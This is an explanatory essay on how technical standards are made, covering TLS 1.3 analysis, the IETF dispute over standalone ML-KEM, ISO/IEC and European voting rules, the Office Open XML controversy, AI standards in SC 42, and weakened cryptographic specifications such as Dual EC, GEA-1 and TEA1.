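For most of the history of TLS, the IETF learned about flaws in the protocol from people who had broken it. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) contrasts this with how the working group designed TLS 1.3, which it published in 2018.

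The IETF's handling of RC4, an old cipher, shows how the reactive process worked. In 2011 researchers demonstrated an attack on another family of ciphers in TLS 1.0, and many websites switched to RC4 to avoid it. Two years later Paterson, Bernstein and others showed that RC4 also leaked parts of messages, and the IETF banned it in 2015. In another case, the engineers already knew about the weakness. When they wrote TLS 1.2 in 2008, they noted that programs took very slightly different times to check certain messages, but said they did not believe the difference was large enough to exploit. Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in 2013. After each attack the IETF had to find a fix that worked with the huge number of devices already using the protocol, so it preferred small patches.

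The TLS 1.3 working group asked researchers to attack the design while it could still change. Van der Merwe's thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, calls this "analysis-prior-to-deployment". Much of the work used formal models. A researcher describes the protocol's messages in a precise language, along with an attacker who can read, block and alter everything on the network. A program then searches for steps that would let the attacker learn a key or impersonate somebody. The program may find an attack, prove that none exists in the model, or run out of time.

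#### What the analysis found

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled the tenth draft and found no flaws in its main modes. When they added a feature the group planned to include, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection had begun, their tool found an attack.

In outline, a client connects to the attacker's server, which opens its own connection to a bank. The attacker can make the two connections' message records match by having both resume earlier sessions. The bank then asks for proof of identity, and the attacker passes the request to the client, which signs the record of its own connection, as the protocol requires. The attacker forwards the signature to the bank, which finds that it matches its own record and takes the attacker for the client. The working group fixed this by making the signature also cover a check value that depends on each connection's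 secret keys, so a signature from one connection is no longer valid on the other.

Other researchers found a way to make two parties that both supported TLS 1.3 fall back to an older version with weaker protection. The group responded by having a server that falls back put a fixed marker, which includes the letters DOWNGRD, into a random number that the attacker can't change undetected. A client that supports TLS 1.3 closes the connection if it finds the marker, because the two should not have fallen back.

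The working group also dropped ciphers it considered outdated and redesigned the way TLS derives keys so that researchers could analyse it more easily (Rescorla, 2018, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). It removed a method of key exchange under which anyone who later obtained a server's long-term key could decrypt old recordings of traffic. Banks that relied on this method to inspect their own traffic complained (TLSeminar, *Understanding and Securing TLS*), but a later proposal to let network operators decrypt TLS 1.3 traffic failed.

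#### What the analysis missed

When browser makers tested running code for drafts of TLS 1.3, they found a problem that no formal model contained. Some firewalls and other network equipment did not recognise the new messages and cut the connection. The group changed the opening messages to look like those of a resumed TLS 1.2 session, and most of the equipment let them through.

Nobody noticed one flaw until after publication. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that an attack is possible when two machines share a secret key in advance and each can act as either client or server. The attacker sends a machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but treats the connection as one to the other machine. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that only one of the two machines ever acted as the client, which is not always true in practice.

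TLS 1.3 is still a clear improvement, and it hasn't suffered anything like the earlier run of attacks. But the IETF wrote both it and TLS 1.2 under essentially the same rules, so rough consensus alone can't explain the difference. By 2014 researchers had better tools, and a series of famous attacks had made TLS a good subject for an academic career. The working group deserves credit for waiting for the researchers, but it also made their job harder by constantly changing the text, since a proof about one draft may not hold for the next. Cremers and colleagues had to build a new model for draft 21.

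### Who has time to take part

Joining an IETF mailing list is free, but keeping up with a busy one can take as much time as a job. One last call in 2026 drew more than 200 messages in about two weeks, a volume that favours companies with full-time standards staff. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann made a stronger criticism in a 2025 talk on "pay-to-play" standards, describing officials of a standards body who worked as consultants for outsiders wanting a standard of their own.

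Resnick's test should reduce this advantage, because one good objection from an unpaid participant counts for more than a hundred endorsements from paid participants. But it gives the chairs a lot of responsibility, because they decide when the group has answered an objection. Both problems became acute in a dispute over post-quantum encryption.

### The dispute over standalone ML-KEM

ML-KEM is a method for agreeing on a secret key that should withstand attack by a quantum computer. It came out of NIST's post-quantum contest and became a NIST standard in August 2024. Until then, web browsers had relied on elliptic-curve methods, which a large quantum computer could break. The cautious way to switch is to use a hybrid, which combines the results of the old and new methods, as Google and Cloudflare did when they tried out SIKE. The TLS working group wrote a specification for hybrids. The IESG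 approved it as a Proposed Standard in its *Protocol Action*, and the IETF has since published it as RFC 10024.

The argument is about a separate draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which specifies ML-KEM alone. Connolly co-chairs the working group with Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, but stood aside from the chairs' decisions on the draft.

| Date | Step | Result |
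|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Call for adoption by the working group | Chairs declared consensus to adopt |
| October 2025 | IESG answered two appeals by Bernstein | Adoption stood |
| December 2025 | First working-group last call ended | Chairs found no consensus to publish |
| January 2026 | IAB answered a further appeal | Draft stayed with the working group |
| February 2026 | Second working-group last call | Draft did not advance |
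| June 2026 | IAB answered another appeal | Appeal denied |
| July 2026 | Third working-group last call | Chairs declared rough consensus to publish |
| August 2026 | IETF-wide last call ended | Decision passed to the IESG |

#### The objectors' case

The objectors argue that somebody might break ML-KEM later, as happened to SIKE after years of review, though nobody in the dispute has shown that ML-KEM is broken now. If it is broken, an attacker who recorded encrypted traffic today could read every recorded session that relied on ML-KEM alone. Hybrid sessions, which also use an older method, would stay protected until the attacker also had a large quantum computer. The older method also limits the damage from programming mistakes in new code.

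The hybrid, however, adds very little overhead. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, puts it at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, says that the draft breaches the working group's charter and an IETF policy on resisting mass surveillance. He also objects to the influence of the NSA, which wants standalone ML-KEM and, as the Dual_EC_DRBG affair showed, has reason to prefer weaker cryptography.

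The cryptographer Tanja Lange raised the more practical worry that buyers who see an RFC will assume the IETF endorses its contents, whatever label the RFC carries.

#### The answers

Supporters replied that people who want hybrids can go on using them. They also pointed to running code. David Adrian (2025) argued that the IETF values running code and that the draft represented it. By February 2026, Viktor Dukhovni could show OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, making connections with standalone ML-KEM. This is good evidence that the specification is usable, but not evidence about whether anyone will break ML-KEM.

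When the chairs asked the group a third time, *WG Last Call* (Salowey, 2026) listed what had changed. The official registry of TLS options would now mark a hybrid as recommended, but not the standalone versions. The group had forbidden programs to reuse key material across connections, which settled a privacy complaint. Three other standards bodies, two for mobile networks and one for Wi-Fi, wanted a stable document to refer to.

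Salowey also cited new formal analysis as support for the security of ML-KEM in TLS. Earlier proofs about TLS 1.3 relied on a property of the older key exchange, in which each side combines its own secret with the other's public value and both get the same answer. In ML-KEM, one side picks a secret and encrypts it for the other, so those proofs did not apply. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who opposes the draft, had updated a model to cover both kinds of key exchange. His work also supports the finding that a hybrid stays secure if one of its two components fails, a protection that standalone ML-KEM lacks.

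Some of the argument improved the text. One critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, wrote that the latest version resolved his technical objections. Another, Jacob Appelbaum, noticed that ML-KEM reveals a number straight from the sender's random-number generator to the other party. If the generator is weak in the way Dual_EC_DRBG was, the other party could use that number to predict later ones. The original entry in NIST's contest hashed the number first as a precaution, but NIST removed that step when it wrote the standard. The TLS chairs added a warning about this risk.

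#### Counting without voting

In the third last call, people were asked whether they supported publication and told to "refrain from further discussion", since most arguments had come up many times. That was understandable after fifteen months, but it made the call look a lot like a ballot, and both sides treated it as one. On his campaign page (2026), Bernstein complained that the NSA was "packing the room" and urged readers to join the list and object. In *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), he counted 82 objectors, and six NSA employees among the supporters. Gutmann (2026) thought both sides had tried to stack the vote, and that the IETF does vote, whatever it calls the procedure. Another participant in the thread replied that it does not vote, and that chairs are free to ignore dozens of people who turn up in July to oppose a draft.

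On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that more people had supported publication than opposed it, but Salowey did not base the decision on that. He put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how the chairs had arrived at this. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that no particular threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

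Setting newcomers aside is consistent with Resnick's advice, but a fraction of a selected group is still a head count, and it does not show whether the group had answered the main objection. To the objectors, the missing backup is like Resnick's example of missing protection against congestion, a defect that remains however many people approve the document. The chairs treated the backup more like his example of the elegant algorithm, an idea that the group had considered and turned down. Reasonable people can hold either view, because the disagreement is about how much risk to accept and no experiment will settle it soon. The chairs therefore needed to explain, objection by objection, why they found the answers sufficient. Ivezic, a consultant who thinks publication is defensible, also criticises them for not doing so. NIST published its reasons for choosing AES, so critics could check them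 line by line, which they cannot do with "roughly 7/10".

#### What the appeals examined

Bradner's rules allow an appeal against a bad technical choice, but the answers to these appeals dealt mainly with procedure and discretion. In its reply to the first, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG found that its security area directors had followed the procedure, and declined to rule directly on whether the group had reached consensus to adopt the draft. After the second appeal, an area director reviewed the adoption call and agreed with the chairs. The IAB denied an appeal in June 2026. It later explained, in a clarification quoted in the same mailing-list thread, that it had not found the chairs' decision to be outside the discretion that IETF rules give them.

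Bernstein argues that the appeal bodies are not independent either, since most of their members work for defence contractors. His definition of a defence contractor is very broad and includes Google, Cisco, Nokia and Comcast. A company that sells to the military does not necessarily want weak encryption in its own products. The NSA's interest is easier to establish, because anyone can see in the IETF's open archive which NSA employees wrote in and what they said. The European Commission, by contrast, could not see who employed the experts writing its AI standards. The only part of the IETF process that was not open was how the chairs weighed what they had read.

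#### Where the draft stands

The IESG's *Last Call* to the whole IETF closed on 13 August 2026. The day before, Melnikov (2026) reviewed the draft for the IETF's security directorate and found it ready, adding that judging the strength of ML-KEM was not the reviewer's job. That division of labour is normal, since NIST had already assessed the algorithm itself, but the objectors were asking whether TLS should ever depend on it alone.

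As of mid-August the IESG had yet to decide on the ML-KEM draft. In July it approved a similar document on using ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme, without a conventional scheme alongside it. If the IESG approves the ML-KEM draft, it will become an Informational RFC for an option that the registry does not recommend. Ivezic warns that purchasing officers tend to check only for the letters "RFC", and urges auditors to read the registry instead.

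## Formal committees and voting by national bodies

In the ML-KEM dispute, outsiders couldn't check how the chairs had weighed what they read. At ISO and IEC, and at CEN and CENELEC in Europe, countries settle such questions by voting, so anyone with the totals can check the result. A country's national body, such as the British Standards Institution, is supposed to consult companies, officials, researchers and consumer groups at home and then cast one vote.

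### How ISO and IEC write a standard

In 2026 ISO and IEC adopted a single rulebook for the first time. The rulebook, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), lets each national body choose its role in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A national body that stays out of the committee can still vote on the two most important drafts, the enquiry draft and the final draft.

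P-members appoint most of the working group experts who write the text. These experts act in a personal capacity, so an engineer from a software company does not formally represent the company or the country. One national body runs the secretariat and nominates the committee's chair, who has no vote but judges when the members have reached consensus.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | What the draft needs to move on |
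|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes, and at least four or five P-members willing to supply experts |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | National bodies comment, on several drafts if necessary | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
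| Enquiry | All national bodies may vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks | |

If a draft passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise countries vote again on the final text, which they can only accept or reject. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached this last vote within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

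#### How a draft with two-thirds support can fail

Suppose 30 P-members vote on an enquiry draft, 21 in favour and nine against. That is 70% support, above the required two-thirds. Ten countries outside the committee also vote, seven in favour and three against. The draft fails because 12 of the 40 votes, or 30%, are negative, and the limit is one-quarter.

It would pass if two countries switched from no to yes, because ten negative votes out of 40 is exactly a quarter. If opponents were only willing to abstain, three would have to. Abstentions don't count, so that would leave nine negative votes out of 37, or 24%.

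The limit on negative votes is therefore often the harder of the two tests. If only P-members vote, a draft needs 75% support to pass. It can pass with less support from P-members only if votes from outside the committee lower the overall share of negative votes. ISO notes that the count includes countries that took no part in writing the standard. Those countries can block a draft that the participants support, or help pass one that nearly a third of them oppose. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a country can't openly block a standard for purely political reasons.

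### How the European rules differ

CEN and CENELEC also work through national delegations and individual experts, but larger countries have more weight in the final vote. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a CEN draft needs 55% of the votes, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. A CENELEC draft needs a simple majority of countries and 71% of a weighted vote. A joint committee follows the rules of whichever organisation leads the project.

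A country can ignore an ISO standard, but once a European standard passes under the normal count of all members' votes, every member must adopt the identical text, even if it voted no. Members must also withdraw any conflicting national standard, normally within six months. While a European standard is being developed, they must not publish a competing national one.

When the European Commission has requested a standard, votes are counted twice, once for all members and once for a core class that includes the EU countries. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the core members' result decides if the two differ. European consumer, environmental and trade-union organisations may submit an opinion during the final vote, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*, but they can't vote.

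CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts the final vote from eight weeks to four, starting in late 2026. From early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry vote will normally go straight to publication, and countries will vote again only if the committee makes technical changes. (JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act, already had a shortened procedure.) Little is lost when the text stays the same, since the countries have already approved it. But the new rule gives a committee in a hurry a reason to put off a useful correction until the next edition, because accepting it would mean another vote.

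### What governments get from this system

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product should generally base its rules on the relevant international standard, if one exists. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which standards count as international, including openness, transparency and consensus. ISO and IEC built their procedures around these principles, though other bodies can also try to meet them.

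Each country has one vote at ISO, so Malta's vote counts as much as China's. A large company can't gain more votes by sending more staff, as it might try to on a mailing list, but it can work through subsidiaries and business partners in many countries. A minority of countries can also block a proposal that has a powerful sponsor, as ISO members did when they rejected Simon and Speck, two ciphers from the NSA.

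Committees have to respond to every comment they receive. After an enquiry vote, the secretariat circulates a report that reproduces the comments and gives its observations on each one. This is close to what critics wanted from the TLS chairs, but the committee can still reject a comment. If an important group maintains its opposition, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but the group has no veto.

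Formal committees also maintain old standards well. A committee must review a first edition within five years. It can then revise the standard, withdraw it, or confirm it any number of times for up to 12 years each. An electrical safety standard can therefore stay in use for decades with a committee responsible for keeping it up to date.

### What it costs

The default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, even if drafting takes no time and nobody objects to the text. In practice a committee can spend two years on a preliminary study and then three or four on the project itself. CEN and CENELEC have approved a faster type of document, the European Agile Specification, partly because technology now changes so quickly.

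Taking part is expensive too. ISO and IEC forbid hosts to charge for meetings and encourage remote attendance, but someone must pay for the experts' time and travel. National bodies pay dues that fund most of the Geneva offices' work, and many charge their own participants. Readers also pay, because ISO and IEC own the copyright in the finished standards and sell them.

The process is also much less open than the IETF's. ISO and IEC bar journalists from their meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said there. The secretary may record a meeting to help with the minutes but must destroy the recording once members approve them. CEN and CENELEC tell their members not to share working documents with outsiders. Privacy may help delegates compromise, but it makes capture harder to detect.

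Individuals cannot appeal either, so someone with objections like Bernstein's would have to persuade a national body to take up the case within eight weeks of the decision. A national body can appeal against a draft only if the appeal raises a question of principle or the text might damage the reputation of ISO or IEC.

### Office Open XML, 2007–2008

The best-known dispute over this system concerned Office Open XML, the family of formats behind Word's .docx files. Microsoft developed them and gave 2,000 pages of documentation to Ecma International, an industry association, which turned the formats into an Ecma standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted the standard to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

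ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Some governments wanted to keep their records in an open standard that any company could implement, so ISO's approval could help Microsoft win public contracts.

Ecma submitted Office Open XML through the fast track, which let an outside organisation put a finished standard straight to an enquiry vote without national experts first writing the text or working through several committee drafts. This makes sense for a short specification that people already understand, but Office Open XML ran to thousands of pages, and the ballot lasted five months.

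Google (2007) complained that this was too little time. Its engineers also found undocumented features that would prevent other companies from implementing the format, and dependencies on other Microsoft formats. Google had an interest in the outcome because it sold a competing office product, but anyone with the text could check whether a feature was documented.

#### New members and the first ballot

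As the ballot approached, companies began joining national committees, and several countries became P-members of JTC 1. In Sweden, a group of companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee just before it voted and swung the result to yes. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they took part. Microsoft called the offer a mistake and said it had withdrawn it. The Swedish standards institute cancelled the result because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

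Opponents organised as well. EDRi's *OOXML* reports that IBM lobbied against the draft and that an online petition drew more than 45,000 signatures. But a petition has no weight in an ISO ballot, whereas a new member of a national committee may have a vote on the country's position. The rules on voting between countries did not protect against a sudden change in who decided a country's position.

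The ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and DIS 29500 failed both tests. In the table below, the September figures come from ISO's announcement, reprinted in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*, and the March figures come from ISO (2008).

| | Needed to pass | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-member votes in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

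Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the same result as a success. It counted 51 ISO members in favour, or 74% of all qualified votes, and said that many others would support the format once Ecma had dealt with their comments. Those figures imply that about 18 countries voted against, and the draft would have met the limit on negative votes if one of them had switched to yes. The draft was not close to passing the other test, since support among P-members was 21 points lower than among all voters. It therefore did much better with countries outside the committee than with those in it.

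#### Five days for a thousand issues

The fast track continued after the failed vote. National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments, and the rules provided for a meeting to deal with them, after which countries could change their votes. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues. Delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008, which gave them less than two and a half minutes for each issue at eight hours a day.

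Delegates discussed the subjects that national bodies considered most important, such as accessibility and the way the format handled dates. They then voted on the remaining items, mostly without discussion. Countries had until 29 March to reconsider their votes, and enough changed them for the draft to pass.

ISO argued that the revisions had persuaded countries to withdraw their objections, that the delegates themselves had agreed on how to vote, and that the process had been open to national bodies from 104 countries. Ecma made real changes, and some countries may well have switched their votes because of them. But the vote totals don't show whether a country switched because it found the new text convincing or because the membership of its national committee had changed. They also don't show whether the changes that delegates approved without discussion were any good.

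The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Among other things, they complained about the lack of discussion in Geneva and said that ISO hadn't circulated the full revised text. The technical management boards of ISO and IEC dismissed the appeals. In September 2008, representatives of public bodies in six countries, including Brazil and South Africa, declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use. The standard came out that November.

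Microsoft got its standard, but ISO lost some standing with the governments whose trust is its main advantage. ISO's approval also had little to do with the format's wide use, because Office 2007 was already saving files in it by default more than a year before the second ballot.

#### What the rules say now

The current directives would have stopped Ecma's submission in September 2007. Two-thirds of P-members voting must agree to consider an outside document before it can go to an enquiry vote. The adoption process ends if the enquiry vote fails, or if it succeeds but the comments show that the text needs immediate changes. In either case, the committee can move the document into the ordinary drafting process if the submitter agreed to this in advance. Countries no longer get a month to change their votes after a single meeting.

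The rules on membership are less strict. A national body can still become a P-member at any time, and each country largely decides who sits on its national committee. A company with partners in many countries could therefore try the same thing again, although it would have to keep their support through more stages.

### SC 42, the joint committee on AI

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1. According to ISO, SC 42 dates from 2017, the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab is its chair until the end of 2027. It covers AI in general and advises other committees that deal with AI in their own fields. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020. iTeh's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* gave a total of 45 in spring 2026.

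#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. A company that wants a certificate has to write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. It must assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, choose measures to deal with them, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard.

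ISO and IEC use a common structure for management-system standards, so ISO/IEC 42001 looks much like the older standards for quality management and information security. This makes it easier to adopt, since many companies already have the staff, paperwork and auditors for the older ones.

If a company's chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, an auditor can check whether the company identified this risk, chose a response and followed it up. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often the chatbot may give such advice.

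#### Testing AI systems

SC 42 also worked with the subcommittee on software engineering to write ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which explains how existing software testing standards apply to AI. This needs explaining because an ordinary software test compares a program's output with the correct answer, while a request to summarise a report has many acceptable answers. The document helps testers plan and organise their work, but it doesn't define what score counts as safe.

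It is also a Technical Specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing. Approval requires two-thirds of P-member votes, with no separate limit on negative votes from all countries, and competing specifications can coexist. This lets SC 42 publish useful guidance sooner, but the document represents weaker agreement than a full International Standard.

#### Why agreement is easier on procedures

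ISO and IEC tell their committees to specify performance rather than design whenever possible. For AI, that would mean standards that set how well a system must do on a test. But the best-known standard from their joint AI committee is about procedures, and NIST found in 2024 that only a small part of the committee's work was mainly about measurement.

The voting rules probably contribute to this. Suppose a draft limits how often a chatbot may help with a dangerous request. Countries whose companies would fail have a reason to vote no, and they need only slightly more than a quarter of the votes to block it. If the draft instead asks each company to set and document its own limit, hardly any companies would fail, and far fewer countries have a reason to object.

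Countries also disagree about which requests are dangerous and what counts as unfair treatment. The directives warn committees against favouring the requirements of particular countries. A procedure can tell a company to identify the laws that apply to it and leave each country to supply its own laws, but countries would have to settle their disagreement before they could set a single worldwide pass mark.

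Another problem is that a pass mark experts choose in the first working draft may be several years old at publication, and AI systems could have changed a great deal by then. A requirement to review risks at regular intervals goes out of date much more slowly. The committee can revise a standard early, but the revision has to go through most of the same stages.

Still, formal committees can agree on pass marks when they have a good test. Under ISO's standard for child-resistant packaging, testers give packages to a panel of young children, and a specified share of the children must fail to open them. People in different countries broadly agree on what the test measures and why it matters. Researchers have no equally accepted test for whether an AI system will deceive its users, so SC 42 would have to agree on how to measure deception before its members could vote on how much to allow.

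## How a specification is weakened, and what catches it

A contest, a mailing list or a voting committee can approve a weakened specification, one that protects less than it appears to. Sometimes an author weakens it on purpose, by hiding a flaw in the design or by supplying a constant (a fixed number that every user copies from the standard) without saying where it came from. A standards body may keep a design secret, so that buyers have to take its strength on trust. A sponsor who fails at one body can look for another that will publish the same idea, which is called forum shopping. Often nobody means any harm, and the members can agree only on wording that every product already satisfies.

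The best-documented case is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, the NIST random-number generator whose exposure in 2013 also cast suspicion on SHA-3. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the generator's history from drafts, committee papers and emails, many released through freedom-of-information requests. Bernstein and Lange are long-standing critics of the NSA, but they quote the documents at length.

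### How two constants could hide a key

Software needs random numbers to make secret keys. A random number generator starts with a little real randomness, which it stores as a secret state. At each step it uses the current state to calculate an output and a new state, so anyone who learns the state can predict every later output.

Dual EC does this with points on an elliptic curve. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* gives another point, *sP*. A computer can work out *sP* quickly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*.

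The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. When the state is *s*, the generator outputs the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*, without its first 16 bits, and takes the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next state. There is always some whole number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. A user who has only the two points can't find it, but whoever chose them could have started from *d* and calculated one point from the other. That person could then predict the generator's output:

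1. Collect one output, which many protocols send unencrypted, and try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits to recover *sQ*.
2. Multiply by *d*. Since *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*, the result gives the next state.
3. Calculate every later output, including those that become secret keys.

A close reader of the standard can tell that *d* exists, but not whether anyone kept it. The designer could have ruled that out by deriving *Q* with a public method that leaves nobody knowing *d*, such as hashing a well-known phrase.

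### Nine years from discovery to removal

The NSA supplied Dual EC, but NIST did not name a designer in the documents it published at the time. In October 2004 John Kelsey, who co-wrote the standard at NIST, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could work out *d*. Johnson added that *Q* could also be generated by a public recipe, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and had not let Johnson discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered.

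By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a cryptography company, had worked out the attack. They took part in the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee drafting a parallel standard, but apparently didn't tell the committee about the attack. Certicom sought patents on exploiting the weakness and on avoiding it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to ANSI the same year. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification.

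NIST responded with an appendix that explained how users could generate their own points and advised them not to. NIST also refused to certify any product that used self-generated points, so a company that needed certification had to accept the NSA's points.

Academics found another fault before publication. Kristian Gjøsteen showed in March 2006 that the outputs were noticeably biased, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved on his attack in May. Outputting far fewer bits per step would have stopped these attacks and closed the back door, which nobody had yet described in public. NIST published the standard in June without this change.

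In August 2007, Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow explained the possible back door publicly in a short talk at a cryptography conference. Bruce Schneier then warned readers of *Wired* not to use the generator. NIST wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard. But an outsider could hardly produce such evidence, because anyone who had *d* would keep quiet. NIST could easily have generated a new *Q*.

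An edit to the standard in March 2007 made the back door easier to use. Under the 2006 text, mixing extra input into the generator could often block the attack. The edit added a step that made the attack work despite the extra input. The step's official purpose was to limit the damage if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done this more thoroughly. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* credits Lange with noticing the edit in January 2014. Two other researchers had already realised that the back door depended on this step, but had assumed it was there from the start.

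In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft revision of the standard. The removal came nearly seven years after the public warning and about nine years after people outside the government first worked out the attack.

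### RSA Security and Juniper

Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, although most cryptographers thought it was dead by the end of 2007, partly because it ran thousands of times slower than its rivals. RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE library, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the company had done so under a $10 million deal with the NSA. RSA denied ever knowingly weakening a product.

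In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others tested how useful the back door would have been against TLS. They replaced the two points in several libraries with points whose *d* they knew and then attacked connections. With 16 processors they recovered the generator's state from one version of BSAFE in under three seconds, and from another in about an hour. The government-validated version of OpenSSL failed its self-test whenever Dual EC was switched on, so probably nobody used it there. The validation process had missed both the back door and the broken code.

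Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, used Dual EC with its own *Q* and passed the output through a second generator that should have hidden it. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewall software. The following year, Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed that a bug had made the software skip the second generator, and that somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012. Anyone who knew the number matching the new *Q* could read traffic that customers believed was private. Nobody has publicly proved who made the change. But replacing one constant was enough to let someone else exploit the weakness, so a government that plants a back door can't count on being the only one to use it.

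Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own equipment and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. His account would explain why the NSA wanted its points in the standard, but not why it would pay RSA to use them. Nobody outside the agency has seen *d*, so the case for deliberate sabotage rests on the leaked memos and the pattern of events, which together are strong evidence.

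### What NIST changed

NIST reviewed its own procedures after the scandal and asked for public comments in 2014 and 2015. At the request of NIST's director, its outside advisory committee also convened a panel of experts, including Ronald Rivest, a designer of the AES finalist RC6. The panel urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Kelsey's notes on an early draft show why NIST needed them. Beside a passage on the security of Dual EC, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from several people, including "one of the NSA guys".

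The new rules appeared in March 2016 as NISTIR 7977. NIST (2016) committed to documenting the provenance of its standards, releasing every draft for public comment and explaining how it had dealt with the comments. It also promised never to knowingly conceal a security property, and to make every effort to keep other organisations' contributions from compromising a standard. Its technical reviews must include a precise statement of what a design protects against, with as few assumptions as possible.

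These rules would have made it much harder to get Dual EC approved. NIST would have had to name the NSA as the designer, and a precise security claim would have had to include the assumption that nobody knew how *P* and *Q* were related, which would have given readers reason to ask who chose them. But NIST published the standard even though it had already heard about the problem. NIST still makes the final decision under the new rules, and it concedes that following them is "necessary but insufficient".

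An explanation for a constant does not always remove suspicion. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) examines how hard it would be for an attacker to choose a weak elliptic curve that the public would still accept. Suppose one curve in a million has a weakness that only the attacker knows about. The attacker can invent a million plausible recipes by varying the hash function, the starting phrase and the order of the steps, then publish the one that gives a weak curve. The team demonstrated this kind of manipulation by using plausible recipes to generate curves whose constants contained the string "BADA55". A standards body can prevent this by fixing the recipe before anybody knows what it will produce, much as the SHA-3 contest fixed its security requirements in advance.

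### Secret designs at ETSI

Dual EC's design was public, but the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) kept two of its ciphers secret for decades. Outsiders eventually found that both were far weaker than their key lengths implied.

GEA-1, a cipher from 1998, encrypted data on early mobile internet connections with a 64-bit key. Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and published their analysis in 2021. The cipher loads the key into three registers. Two of these hold 64 bits in total, but the loading method lets them start in only 2^40 of the 2^64 possible combinations. An attacker therefore has about 17 million times less work to do than the key length suggests. The team generated a million random designs of the same kind, and none came close to being as weak, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. ETSI acknowledged that export rules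 had limited the cipher's strength.

TEA1 is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system that police forces, railways and power companies use. In 2023 Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, disclosed that TEA1 cuts its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. The researchers had extracted the algorithm from a second-hand radio. ETSI rejected the term "back door" and again pointed to export controls, but agreed later that year to publish the TETRA ciphers.

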